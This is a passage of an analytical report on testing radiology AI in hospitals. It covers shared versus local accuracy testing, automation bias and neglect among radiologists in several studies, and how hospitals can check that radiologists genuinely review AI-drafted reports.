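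The hospital should have its record of disagreements working before it gives everyone access. The evaluators thought that following up cases where the reader and the AI disagreed would help in studying outcomes, but warned that the data are hard to capture in live use. A hospital that can't collect them from a handful of super users is unlikely to collect them from a whole department, and without them it will fail the third test of a collaborative tool.

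### Local or shared testing

If all 66 trusts in the NHS programme had tested the illustrative tool on consecutive scans at 5% prevalence, they would have needed about 215,000 scans in total, and each would have measured sensitivity only to within five percentage points. A single shared test with 1,500 diseased patients would narrow the margin to less than two points, and suppliers could enter their products for direct comparison. A Dutch initiative, Project AIR, has already tested commercial products this way. Its researchers, quoted by MedImaging, think radiology departments may one day refuse to buy from suppliers that don't take part. Ramsay and colleagues also suggest considering national procurement, which would free the networks to help with installation.

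The case for testing a tool at every hospital is that its accuracy depends on the scanners, settings and patients as well as the software. Awais and Rehman compare this testing to the way hospitals track antibiotic resistance locally because bacteria differ from place to place. A national average could hide one hospital where the tool fails. A national test also cannot show whether a particular hospital's PACS sends the tool the right images.

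Hospitals would do better to choose a product using shared tests and keep local testing for finding faults on site. Local tests could then be much smaller. With 50 diseased scans, a hospital would usually notice if the tool's sensitivity had fallen from 88% to 70%, although it would probably miss a fall to 83%. Even a hospital without data scientists could run a test of this size, followed by a silent run to count the alerts. Teaching hospitals with an isolated test environment like the one in Leeds could do the larger comparisons for everyone else if they were paid to.

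## Reading a scan with the AI's answer on the screen

Acceptance testing measures a tool on its own, but a patient's diagnosis comes from a radiologist who may or may not follow the tool. An accurate tool can therefore make little difference. In breast screening, radiologists with AI found more cancers than radiologists without it. Elsewhere the results are weaker. In a large experiment with chest X-rays, access to an AI that was more accurate than most of the radiologists did not improve their average accuracy.

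### When a radiologist and an AI beat either alone

Together, a radiologist and an AI can beat either alone only if they make mistakes on different scans. In an invented example, each judges whether 100 X-rays show a fracture. Both get 70 scans right, only the radiologist gets another 10 right, only the AI gets another 14 right, and both get the other six wrong. Alone, the radiologist gets 80 right and the AI gets 84.

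The two disagree on 24 scans. If the radiologist always knew whose answer to trust, they would get 94 right. The actual result depends on how the radiologist settles the disagreements:

| What the radiologist does | Own correct answers kept (of 10) | AI's correct answers accepted (of 14) | Scans right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 14 | 84 |
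| Trusts the AI too little | 9 | 3 | 82 |
| Trusts the AI too much | 2 | 11 | 83 |
| Judges fairly well | 9 | 9 | 88 |
| Always picks the right answer | 10 | 14 | 94 |

The radiologist has to resolve at least 15 of the 24 disagreements correctly to do better than the AI alone. This example counts a missed fracture and a false alarm as equally bad, so a hospital that worries more about misses should do the calculation separately for patients with and without fractures.

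*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the clinician never changes an answer on which the two agree, the clinician and the AI together do better than either alone exactly when the clinician's overrides are right more often than wrong, and so are the clinician's switches to the AI's answer. The radiologist who trusts the AI too little overrides it 20 times and is right only nine times.

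In practice, radiologists and AI tend to err on different scans. At Northwell Health, a large US health system, radiologists read 3,856 CT scans of the brain's arteries without seeing the output of Aidoc's aneurysm software. According to Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026), the software found 84.6% of the aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) and the radiologists found 71.8%. The software found 55 that the radiologists had not reported, enough to raise detection by 39%. The percentages imply that the radiologists found about 30 that the software missed. AuntMinnie's *AANS* reports a similar pattern for a different product on about 11,600 scans. That software found 150 aneurysms that radiologists had missed and missed 63 that they had found.

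The 39% is a potential gain, because the Northwell radiologists never had to decide whether to believe the AI. That decision would have been hard. The software's positive predictive value was 78.2%, so it must have raised about 46 false alarms, and between 54% and 61% of the flags that only the AI raised would have been real. A radiologist who accepted them all would have found 55 more aneurysms and sent roughly 40 other patients for tests they didn't need.

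### Trusting the AI too much or too little

Radiologists show automation bias when they accept an AI's answer that their own examination of the scan should have led them to reject. They show automation neglect when they give an AI's answer less weight than its accuracy deserves. The same radiologist can do both on different scans.

To measure automation bias, researchers can have people read the same scans with and without AI, and include scans on which the AI is wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Detection of Cerebral Aneurysms*, with nine readers and 20 MRI scans of brain arteries. Half the scans had at least one false AI mark, and the readers looked at the marks before the plain images. They rated an aneurysm as more likely where the AI had wrongly marked one.

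Inexperienced readers accounted for most of the effect. Three trainees with at most a year in neuroradiology recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for the false marks when they used the AI and nine when they didn't. The three most experienced readers recommended six with it and eight without it. But the trainees also gained the most from the AI. They found all the real aneurysms with it and only 69% without it, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. These figures are imprecise because the scans contained only 12 aneurysms. The experiment also didn't test whether readers miss aneurysms that the AI misses, which may be the greater danger.

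An earlier mammography experiment, cited by Kim and colleagues, had a similar result. Radiologists tended to favour the AI's classification even when it was wrong, though this tendency weakened with experience.

Readers may follow the AI even when their own judgement differs. Two of the readers in the aneurysm experiment said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to recommend follow-up for an AI mark they doubted. In a hospital's records, this would look the same as automation bias.

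A simple way to measure automation neglect is to count how often people keep a wrong answer after the AI has shown them the right one. Campagner and colleagues report these counts for seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and then gave a final answer. In one study, 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions on MRI with help from a simulated AI. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched only 46 times out of 284. When their first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, they kept it 202 times out of 223. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77%, while the AI alone scored 80%.

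Clinicians with AI beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the clinicians seem more stubborn than discouraged, because in all four studies they kept at least 85% of their correct answers when the AI disagreed and, when they were wrong, accepted no more than 41% of its corrections.

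### An experiment with 227 radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history or both. For each possible abnormality, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai provided the reference answers.

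The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own estimate would have beaten 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

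The average was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, or when the radiologist had been unsure. It made readings worse when its prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist had been confident that nothing was there.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source of information. In simplified form, their model is:

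log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

The odds are the chance that an abnormality is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when an abnormality is present than when it is absent. Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, and automation neglect means that b is smaller than d.

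In the best-fitting model, the radiologists made a second error besides automation neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. If both are based on the same shadow, the AI's prediction adds less information than it seems to.

A hypothetical case shows how the two errors combine. A radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The AI's prediction would multiply those odds by eight if it were independent evidence, but the radiologist has already taken account of most of what the AI detected, so the correct multiplier is two and the correct probability is 33%. A radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the AI half the proper weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by the square root of eight, about 2.8, and arrives at 41%, which is too high even though the radiologist underweighted the AI.

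Automation neglect alone would not have made the radiologists less accurate, because they would still have moved toward the right answer, though not far enough. Treating the AI's answer as independent of their own reading can make them overshoot, so even an accurate AI can lead them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. That seriously challenges the idea of a collaborative tool. But the main analysis covers only two broad types of abnormality on chest X-rays, and the radiologists were new to this AI, so the study doesn't show how they would have done after a year of using it. The artificial setting is a weaker objection, since they were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the scans at Stanford.

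It is hard to predict which radiologists will benefit. A 2024 analysis of 140 of them found that their accuracy without AI did not consistently predict who would. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) covered all 227 radiologists and 15 findings, and measured accuracy by whether each diagnosis matched the experts'. On this measure, average accuracy rose slightly with AI, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Less accurate radiologists gained more, and among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched how often they were right also gained more.

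Both links are weak. A typical difference between radiologists in either trait (one standard deviation) was associated with a difference of only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the gain from AI. The link with confidence was not statistically significant when Martin measured the match in another standard way. A hospital could not use these results to decide who should see the AI's output.

### Lung clots at a large US hospital system

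*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 CT scans from routine care at eight sites of a large US academic health system between 2012 and 2024. Doctors ordered the scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, and 389 radiologists signed the reports. The sites introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022.

When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed a bright orange alert with a preview of the most important image and a heat map over the suspicious area. Scans without a detected clot kept their place and got a grey marker. The system was designed for triage, but for the typical radiologist, more than 99% of the alerts arrived after the scan was already open, so the AI mostly served as a second opinion.

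The researchers had both the AI's answer and the radiologist's for 53,880 scans. Per 1,000 scans, the results were:

| | AI detected a clot | AI detected no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist diagnosed a clot | 89 | 16 |
| Radiologist diagnosed no clot | 17 | 878 |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues take the gap as a sign that radiologists accept negative results more readily. But the gap could exist without any difference in trust. If the radiologists had ignored the AI and always been right, an AI with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98% would have produced the same agreement rates, because clots are uncommon even among these patients.

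#### Learning or deference

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year of the rollout and about 12% in the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the positive results were usually right, or they may have come to defer to the AI and checked its results less carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider both explanations but can't choose between them because they don't know which positive results were correct.

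An invented example shows why the rejection rate can't settle it. Of every 100 alerts, 85 are correct and 15 are false:

| | First year | Later, if radiologists learned | Later, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts accepted (of 85) | 66 | 84 | 74 |
| False alerts accepted (of 15) | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Alerts rejected (of 100) | 30 | 12 | 12 |

A hospital could tell learning from deference by having a panel of experts reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year, without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. If radiologists had accepted a growing share of the alerts the panel judged false, they had become too deferential. The hospital could also hide the AI's output on a random sample of new scans until the radiologist had recorded an answer. This would show how often the alert changed the radiologist's mind, and whether the change was for the better.

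Neither explanation fits the data perfectly. If the AI kept flagging about 11% of scans, the fall in rejections should have added roughly two clot diagnoses per 100 scans, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no discernible change in the diagnosis rate. That rate varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, which could hide a rise of that size. Alternatively, the AI may have raised fewer false alarms over time, so radiologists had less to reject. The researchers report that the supplier improved the interface but the core functionality stayed the same.

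#### Differences between radiologists

Five years after the rollout began, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive results, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. The rejection rate at the sceptical end had fallen from about 65% to 30% in two years. It then rose again, perhaps because some radiologists had become too trusting and corrected themselves.

Some of the spread is probably due to chance. The AI flagged about 5,700 scans, divided among 169 radiologists. The 44 who read the fewest had only 300 scans between them, which would have produced about 30 alerts. A radiologist who gets two alerts in a year and rejects one has a rejection rate of 50%. Female radiologists accepted 88% of positive results and male radiologists 82%, a difference that could also be due to chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. Experience made no clear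 difference, unlike in the small aneurysm experiment.

A rejection rate also doesn't show how carefully a radiologist works. The software logged how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over the AI's key image. Those who hovered for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of positive results, while those who rarely hovered and those who hovered most often both accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who rarely hovered were bypassing the alerts, while those who hovered most often were examining them critically.

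#### Follow-up scans and turnaround times

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had AI support, 1,375 had a second scan within 30 days. When only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. When only the AI had detected a clot on the first scan, both found one on 31% of the second scans and neither did on 65%.

The second scans are a poor basis for scoring the first readings. The percentages imply only about 48 patients in the first case and 26 in the second. Treatment can dissolve a clot within a month, and a new clot can form, so a second scan may differ even if the first reading was correct. Patients who return for another scan are unusual, and the radiologists who read the second scans also had the AI's answer.

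The average time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis was 3.6 hours before the AI and 3.7 hours after. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues sometimes call this reading time, but it includes waits for the scanner and in the queue. It can't show whether radiologists spent more or less time on each scan, even though the number of these scans that each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, though the researchers describe death rates as roughly unchanged. The later period included the COVID-19 pandemic and more emergency patients, so the study doesn't provide good evidence either way on whether the AI harmed patients.

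Radiologists at this hospital system could see the AI's answer and overrule it, but it is uncertain whether this was a collaborative tool in the full sense. The researchers reconstructed the disagreements from the supplier's data and the text of radiology reports, so the records needed for the third test of a collaborative tool existed. The test also requires the hospital to study those records, and the researchers don't describe any regular review.

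### When using the AI is optional

A radiologist can also neglect an AI by never looking at it. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared two short periods at one centre. In November 2023, radiologists read X-rays of injured patients without AI. In February 2024, they could choose to use BoneView, a fracture detection tool.

The radiologists found 89% of fractures in the first period and 90% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In February, the AI alone found 93.5%. It detected 57 fractures that the radiologists missed and missed 37 that they detected. Together they found all 567 fractures in the reference diagnoses, so a radiologist who always knew which answer to trust would have missed none of them. However, a single specialist set the reference diagnoses and may have overlooked fractures too.

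Nobody recorded when the radiologists used the AI, so they may never have seen some of the 57 correct marks. Rejecting a mark after looking at it needs a different remedy from not opening the software, so a hospital that makes AI optional should log whether the radiologist opened the result before signing the report.

### What might help

Having radiologists answer before they see the AI's output, as in Germany's PRAIM screening study, protects against automation bias and saves both answers for later study. But it may make automation neglect worse, because people can be reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to. All seven studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed used this order, and in five, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer more often than not. None of the seven is reported to have compared this order with showing the AI's answer first,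 so the order may not be the cause.

Committing to a reading first still seems the best default for a hospital that wants to learn from disagreements, provided that a disagreement leads to a real second look. Gurabi and colleagues suggest testing a rule requiring radiologists to acknowledge or respond to the AI's suggestions. For fractures, they describe a "safety net" much like PRAIM's. It catches more missed fractures but also raises more false alarms, which is often a reasonable trade-off when missing a fracture could do serious harm.

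Radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's probability for each abnormality, but uncertain predictions still made them less accurate. Showing the AI's confidence may therefore not be enough, and a hospital could instead show radiologists only the confident predictions. Agarwal and colleagues' results support this in principle, but the hospital would first need to check on its own scans that the confident predictions were more reliable. Detailed explanations can also persuade people to defer to the AI even when it is wrong, according to research cited by Campagner and colleagues.

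Feedback on overrides deals with the problem more directly, because a radiologist can't learn which answer to trust without finding out which was right. The feedback has to cover whether each override was correct, because if a department tells radiologists only how often they disagree with the AI, the easiest way to improve their score is to stop disagreeing. It should also cover the AI answers they accepted, or nobody will discover the false alarms among them.

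Radiologists will often get too little individual feedback to learn much from it. In the lung clot study, the roughly 5,700 flagged scans average about 34 per radiologist over several years. A department could instead pool its cases and discuss the most instructive disagreements with everyone at a regular meeting. Most of the work would be establishing the right answers, which would require biopsies, later scans or an expert panel.

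Ordinary training has a poor record. Before their experiment, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists figures on the AI's accuracy, showed them its output for 50 example patients and made them pass a comprehension test. The radiologists' average accuracy with the AI still didn't improve. Kim and colleagues showed their readers five examples in which the AI was correct, partly to build trust, and the trainees then trusted it too much. A hospital would do better to include many of the tool's failures from its own acceptance tests in the training, and to have radiologists practise deciding when to overrule it.

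Teaching hospitals have a particular reason to have readers record their own answer before seeing the AI's, because trainees often read a scan before a senior radiologist checks and signs the report. If a trainee accepts a false mark from the AI, the senior radiologist sees what looks like agreement between the two, though the opinion may be the AI's alone. The trainee's earlier answer would show whether the trainee had reached the same conclusion independently.

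## Checking and signing reports drafted by AI

A senior radiologist who signs a trainee's report has to decide whether the text matches the scan. Every radiologist who uses AI drafts, senior or not, has to do the same for text written by software. Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in the Chicago area, has published a detailed evaluation of such drafts in live use.

### How the software writes a draft

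Northwestern's own staff built the model, which drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe how it works:

1. When a technologist finishes an X-ray, a server fetches the images and looks for the patient's most recent earlier X-ray of the same body part.
2. The server places the two side by side in one square picture, 1,024 pixels across.
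3. One part of the model divides the picture into 4,096 small patches and converts them into numbers.
4. Another part takes these numbers and a short text, which gives the type of X-ray, the ordering doctor's reason for it and the age of the earlier one. It then writes the report one word or part of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation.

The model learned from about 4.2 million past X-ray examinations and their reports. It drafts a report in a median of three seconds, so the draft is nearly always ready when the radiologist opens the X-ray.

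The model works from a shrunken copy of the X-ray, so it may miss a faint fracture that the radiologist can see on the original. Because this kind of software writes what usually comes next in a report, it can also produce a sentence with no basis in the image.

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, looked for invented statements in AI-drafted reports at Seoul National University Hospital. Five models drafted reports on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients, without access to earlier scans or clinical notes. Three chest radiologists then rated the drafts and the hospital's original reports without knowing which were which. They counted as invented any statement that a single X-ray can't support, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or, in one draft, a statement about communicating with a physician.

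| Report written by | Serious misses | Invented content | Clearly written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's radiologists | 13.9% | 0.1% | 78.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 0.3% | 82.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 5.4% | 69.7% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 17.4% | 78.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 12.3% | 88.4% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 11.0% | 88.0% |

Lingshu's drafts were among the clearest but had by far the most serious misses, so a radiologist can't judge a draft's accuracy by how well it reads. AIRead did better than the hospital's radiologists, but that result calls for caution because at least one researcher is affiliated with AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, and because trainees wrote many of the hospital's reports, which had a median length of five words.

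In other comparisons, AI drafts did somewhat worse than radiologists' reports. In a 2025 test run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, raters accepted 65.4% of drafts from an earlier Harrison.ai model and 79.6% of radiologists' reports, according to the company's *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). A review, *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, cites a large chest X-ray study with a smaller gap, 70.5% for drafts and 73.3% for radiologists' reports.

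### What a radiologist has to check

A radiologist checking a report drafted by AI has to verify every statement in it and still search the image for anything it leaves out. Because the radiologist can find omissions only by looking at the image, a proper check takes about as much looking as a reading without a draft, and in principle the draft mostly saves dictation.

Radiologists may be tempted to read the AI's draft first and then glance at the image to confirm it, which invites automation bias. Northwestern makes radiologists attest that they have interpreted the X-ray independently and amended the draft as needed. But the attestation, like the signature on the report, doesn't prove that they did. *Regulating the drafting fiction* found a similar weakness in official guidance on AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. The guidance makes the doctor's verification the main safeguard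 but does not define verification consistently.

### Northwestern's 11,980 reports

Between November 2023 and April 2024, 22 Northwestern radiologists used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays. Huang and colleagues compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had read shortly before they started using drafts. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds.

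The radiologists' edits to the median draft amounted to 31% of its words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. Some of these edits were probably stylistic, because the model wrote every draft for each group in the style of one standard radiologist, while the radiologists were used to their own templates. Each edited word was associated with about 1.2 extra seconds, but the amount of clinical content that changed had no significant association with time.

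Northwestern radiologists examined 800 of the X-rays and then rated the reports, without knowing which half were written from AI drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists corrected signed reports about equally often, 17 times with drafts and 16 times without.

This is good evidence against a large drop in quality, but not against a small one. *RADAR* (2026), which tests AI on reviewing CT reports, puts discrepancies at about 3–5% of routine readings. If drafts raised the rate from 4% to 6%, a simple comparison of 400 reports written with drafts and 400 written without them would miss the increase about three times in four.

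### 63 hours or 98

Huang and colleagues put the total time saved at over 63 hours, but saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports comes to 98 hours. They do not explain the difference, but their supplement lists each radiologist's number of reports and average times, which may explain it.

| How the saving is averaged | Saving per report | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| Published average | 29.4 seconds | 98 hours |
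| Each radiologist weighted by number of reports | 18.5 seconds | 61 hours |
| The same, without the radiologist who saved the most hours | 5.1 seconds | 13 hours |

The published average comes from a statistical model and is close to the 28.5 seconds obtained by counting all 22 radiologists equally. Equal counting gives a radiologist who read 29 X-rays and saved more than three minutes on each the same weight as one who read 3,267 and saved three seconds on each. Weighting each radiologist's average saving by their number of reports gives a total of 61 hours saved, close to the paper's 63. According to the paper, drafts also cut the work from roughly 79 radiologist shifts to 67. With eight-hour shifts, that reduction roughly matches the 98 hours, so the two published totals probably rest on different averages. The lower total, 63 hours, is the better estimate of the time the hospital saved.

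One of the 22 radiologists accounts for 49 of the 61 hours saved. The other 21 saved about five seconds per report on average, and seven of them became slower. Huang and colleagues report that the effect stayed significant whichever radiologist they left out, but this is less reassuring if their model gives radiologists with few reports nearly as much weight as the busiest ones.

Comparing radiologists with their own earlier work rules out the possibility that drafts only seemed to save time because faster radiologists adopted them. A general speed-up at the hospital is also unlikely to explain the result, because colleagues who did not use drafts went from 184 to 194 seconds, a change that could be due to chance. But radiologists chose when to use the draft template, and if they chose it more often for simple X-rays, their average time would have fallen even if the drafts saved no time.

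The study therefore shows that drafts may save some radiologists a lot of time at a hospital whose reports trained the model, but it gives little idea of what a typical radiologist elsewhere would save. It also can't distinguish time saved by dictating faster from time saved by looking less carefully, because it timed both together, starting when the radiologist opened the X-ray.

Northwestern's software logs every draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken. This meets the recording part of the third test of a collaborative tool, and the study examined the records. It is less clear whether the hospital has kept examining them. Huang and colleagues say continued study is needed to find out whether performance drifts.

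### A silent test on collapsed lungs

Software can also search AI drafts for urgent findings. From February to April 2024, Northwestern's software checked the draft reports on 97,651 X-rays for signs of a new and serious pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. It excluded patients with a chest tube or recent chest surgery, because their doctors would already know about the problem. It did not show its alerts to anyone.

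The software raised 78 alerts, about one a day, and the radiologists' final reports confirmed a collapsed lung in 56 of them. Radiologists had contacted patients' doctors about 33 collapsed lungs that met the criteria for an alert. The software had flagged 24 of these, or 73%, though with so few cases the true figure could be between about 56% and 85%. This figure also excludes any collapsed lungs that the radiologists missed.

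Alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, while radiologists notified the doctors after 24.5 minutes. A difference of that size will rarely matter, but some delays were far longer. One patient with a large collapse went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later.

In eight of the nine collapses that the alarm missed, the radiologist described a small, suspected or uncertain collapse, while the draft reported no significant collapse. A radiologist who signed those drafts without checking them would have given a false all-clear.

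### Junior radiologists in China

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI drafts with less experienced readers in *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*. Their model, Janus-Pro-CXR, adapts an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and is small enough to run on a laptop. In a trial with 296 patients at three hospitals, two junior radiologists reported each chest X-ray, one unaided and the other by editing the model's draft.

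The unaided radiologists took 147.6 seconds on average, and those with drafts took 120.6, or 18.3% less. Experts also gave the reports from drafts a higher average quality score, 4.36 compared with 4.12. Those scores also varied less, possibly because drafts mainly improved the weakest reports.

Both groups reported the same X-rays, so easier cases can't explain the time saved, as they might at Northwestern, but differences between the two groups of radiologists still could. Bai and colleagues go too far in concluding that the system improves radiologists' diagnostic accuracy. The trial's main measures were experts' opinions of the reports and the time taken, and it did not compare the reports with patients' final diagnoses.

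As another safeguard in the trial, a senior radiologist reviewed both the edited AI draft and a report written without AI before issuing the final one. In ordinary use, the senior radiologist would have only the edited draft and little time to review it. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists at large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, and even experienced double readers miss up to 10% of subtle errors with clinical consequences.

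### Aidoc's First Read

Aidoc, the company that supplies Mercy's platform, also has a drafting product called First Read, which is still investigational. In June 2026 the FDA gave it a Breakthrough designation for chest X-rays, on which it would report more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*).

In November 2026 Aidoc released results from more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, reported in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing whether the radiologist who wrote each one had used First Read. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

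The announcement calls this a "peer-review study", meaning that radiologists rated other radiologists' reports, not that a journal reviewed the research. Aidoc describes the study as preliminary and the raters as independent, but it does not appear to have published a paper on the study, so readers cannot easily tell who employed the raters or funded the work.

How scans came to be read with First Read matters even more. If radiologists used it for simpler scans, or if more careful radiologists adopted it first, their reports would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. Hiding a report's source from raters may not work, because in Bai and colleagues' tests, raters could easily identify reports by two general-purpose models from their wording alone. The result amounts to 20 fewer significant discrepancies per 1,000 CT scans, which would be important if it holds up, so it is worth testing in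 a randomised trial.

### Telling checking from signing

None of these studies measured whether a radiologist had properly examined the image before signing. A hospital can check this in several ways, but all of them can give misleading results.

#### Time per report

Reporting software can log the time from opening a scan to signing the report, so this is the easiest measure to collect. Five seconds is too short to check a chest CT, but a quick reading of a plain X-ray may be adequate. A scan can also stay open for two minutes while nobody looks at it. Averages hide the fastest reports, so a hospital should look at those separately, especially the ones where the draft later proved wrong.

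Studies need to time reporting with a clock, because radiologists can misjudge their own speed. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists in Munich wrote reports with and without AI suggestions. One took 9% longer with the suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance, yet gave the tool four out of five for improving writing speed. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that CT reporting time halved, from 26 minutes to 13, but this needs confirmation because the radiologists reported their own times.

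#### Edits

The number of words a radiologist changes in a draft is a poor sign of whether they checked it against the image. They can rewrite half the draft for style without looking at the image, while an important correction may take only a few words. In one of Northwestern's published examples, the edit concerned whether fluid in the lungs had improved or was unchanged. A hospital should therefore count changes to findings separately from changes to wording.

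Even then, a low count could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody checks them. A hospital can tell the difference if it knows how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose a silent test shows that 5% of a tool's drafts contain a serious error, and a radiologist later makes serious corrections to only 1%. Even if every correction was right, the radiologist caught only one serious error in five. This comparison works only while the silent test's error rate still holds, and it needs many reports per radiologist.

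Pellegrini and colleagues' tool records the radiologist's choices in more detail. It suggests a few words at a time as the radiologist types, but only when the model's confidence is above 50%, and logs whether the radiologist accepts them with a key or keeps typing. The three radiologists accepted 59% of suggestions. But a quick key press, like a signature, doesn't prove that the radiologist checked the text. The suggestions also depend partly on the text so far, so they could reinforce a mistake the radiologist has already made.

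#### Unaided reading of a random sample

A hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the draft or the signed report, then compare the two radiologists' findings. This can reveal omissions that the first radiologist missed in the draft, which logs of time and edits can't.

A hospital needs a large sample to tell whether AI drafts lead to more serious discrepancies in reports, because radiologists disagree even without AI. Northwestern's reviewers were unanimous about the accuracy of only 61% of reports. If 4% of unaided reports have a serious discrepancy, a hospital would need about 550 reports written with drafts and 550 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that drafts had doubled the rate. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5%, it would need about 6,700 of each.

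Northwestern's radiologists averaged 138 seconds per X-ray before they had drafts. At that rate, 1,100 extra readings would take 42 hours, or about two-thirds of the time that drafts saved in the study. The share would shrink if the whole hospital used drafts, because the sample size depends on the error rates, not on how many reports the hospital produces.

However, this audit measures the quality of the final report, not whether anyone checked it. A radiologist who signs excellent drafts without reading them will score well. If AIRead's results in Seoul hold elsewhere, that radiologist might outscore colleagues who write their own reports, until a kind of scan comes up that the software handles badly.

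#### Planted errors

The most direct test is to put known errors into some drafts and count how many the radiologist corrects. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes such an experiment in mammography. Researchers gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong.

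A hospital can't let a false report reach a patient's doctor, so it would have to plant the errors in drafts for past scans filed under test names, or hold the reports until someone has corrected them. The errors also have to be impossible to catch without looking at the scan. If a draft places the same nodule in the left lung in one sentence and the right lung in the next, a careful reader can catch the mistake from the text alone. *RADAR* warns that artificial changes to wording may not resemble real errors. Drafts that the tool got wrong during its silent run would be more realistic, and they should include missed findings as well as invented ones.

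A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of how often one radiologist catches mistakes. If someone catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Planting more would narrow the range, but radiologists who expect frequent errors will check more carefully. A department would learn more by planting a few errors for each radiologist, pooling the results, and using the time and edit logs to choose which kinds of scan to test.

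## Checking the tool after it goes into use

Acceptance tests and planted errors show how a tool and its users perform at the time of testing. The tool's performance can later decline even if nobody changes the tool, which is known as drift. Scans can also stop reaching the software, or radiologists can stop looking at its output.

### What can go wrong

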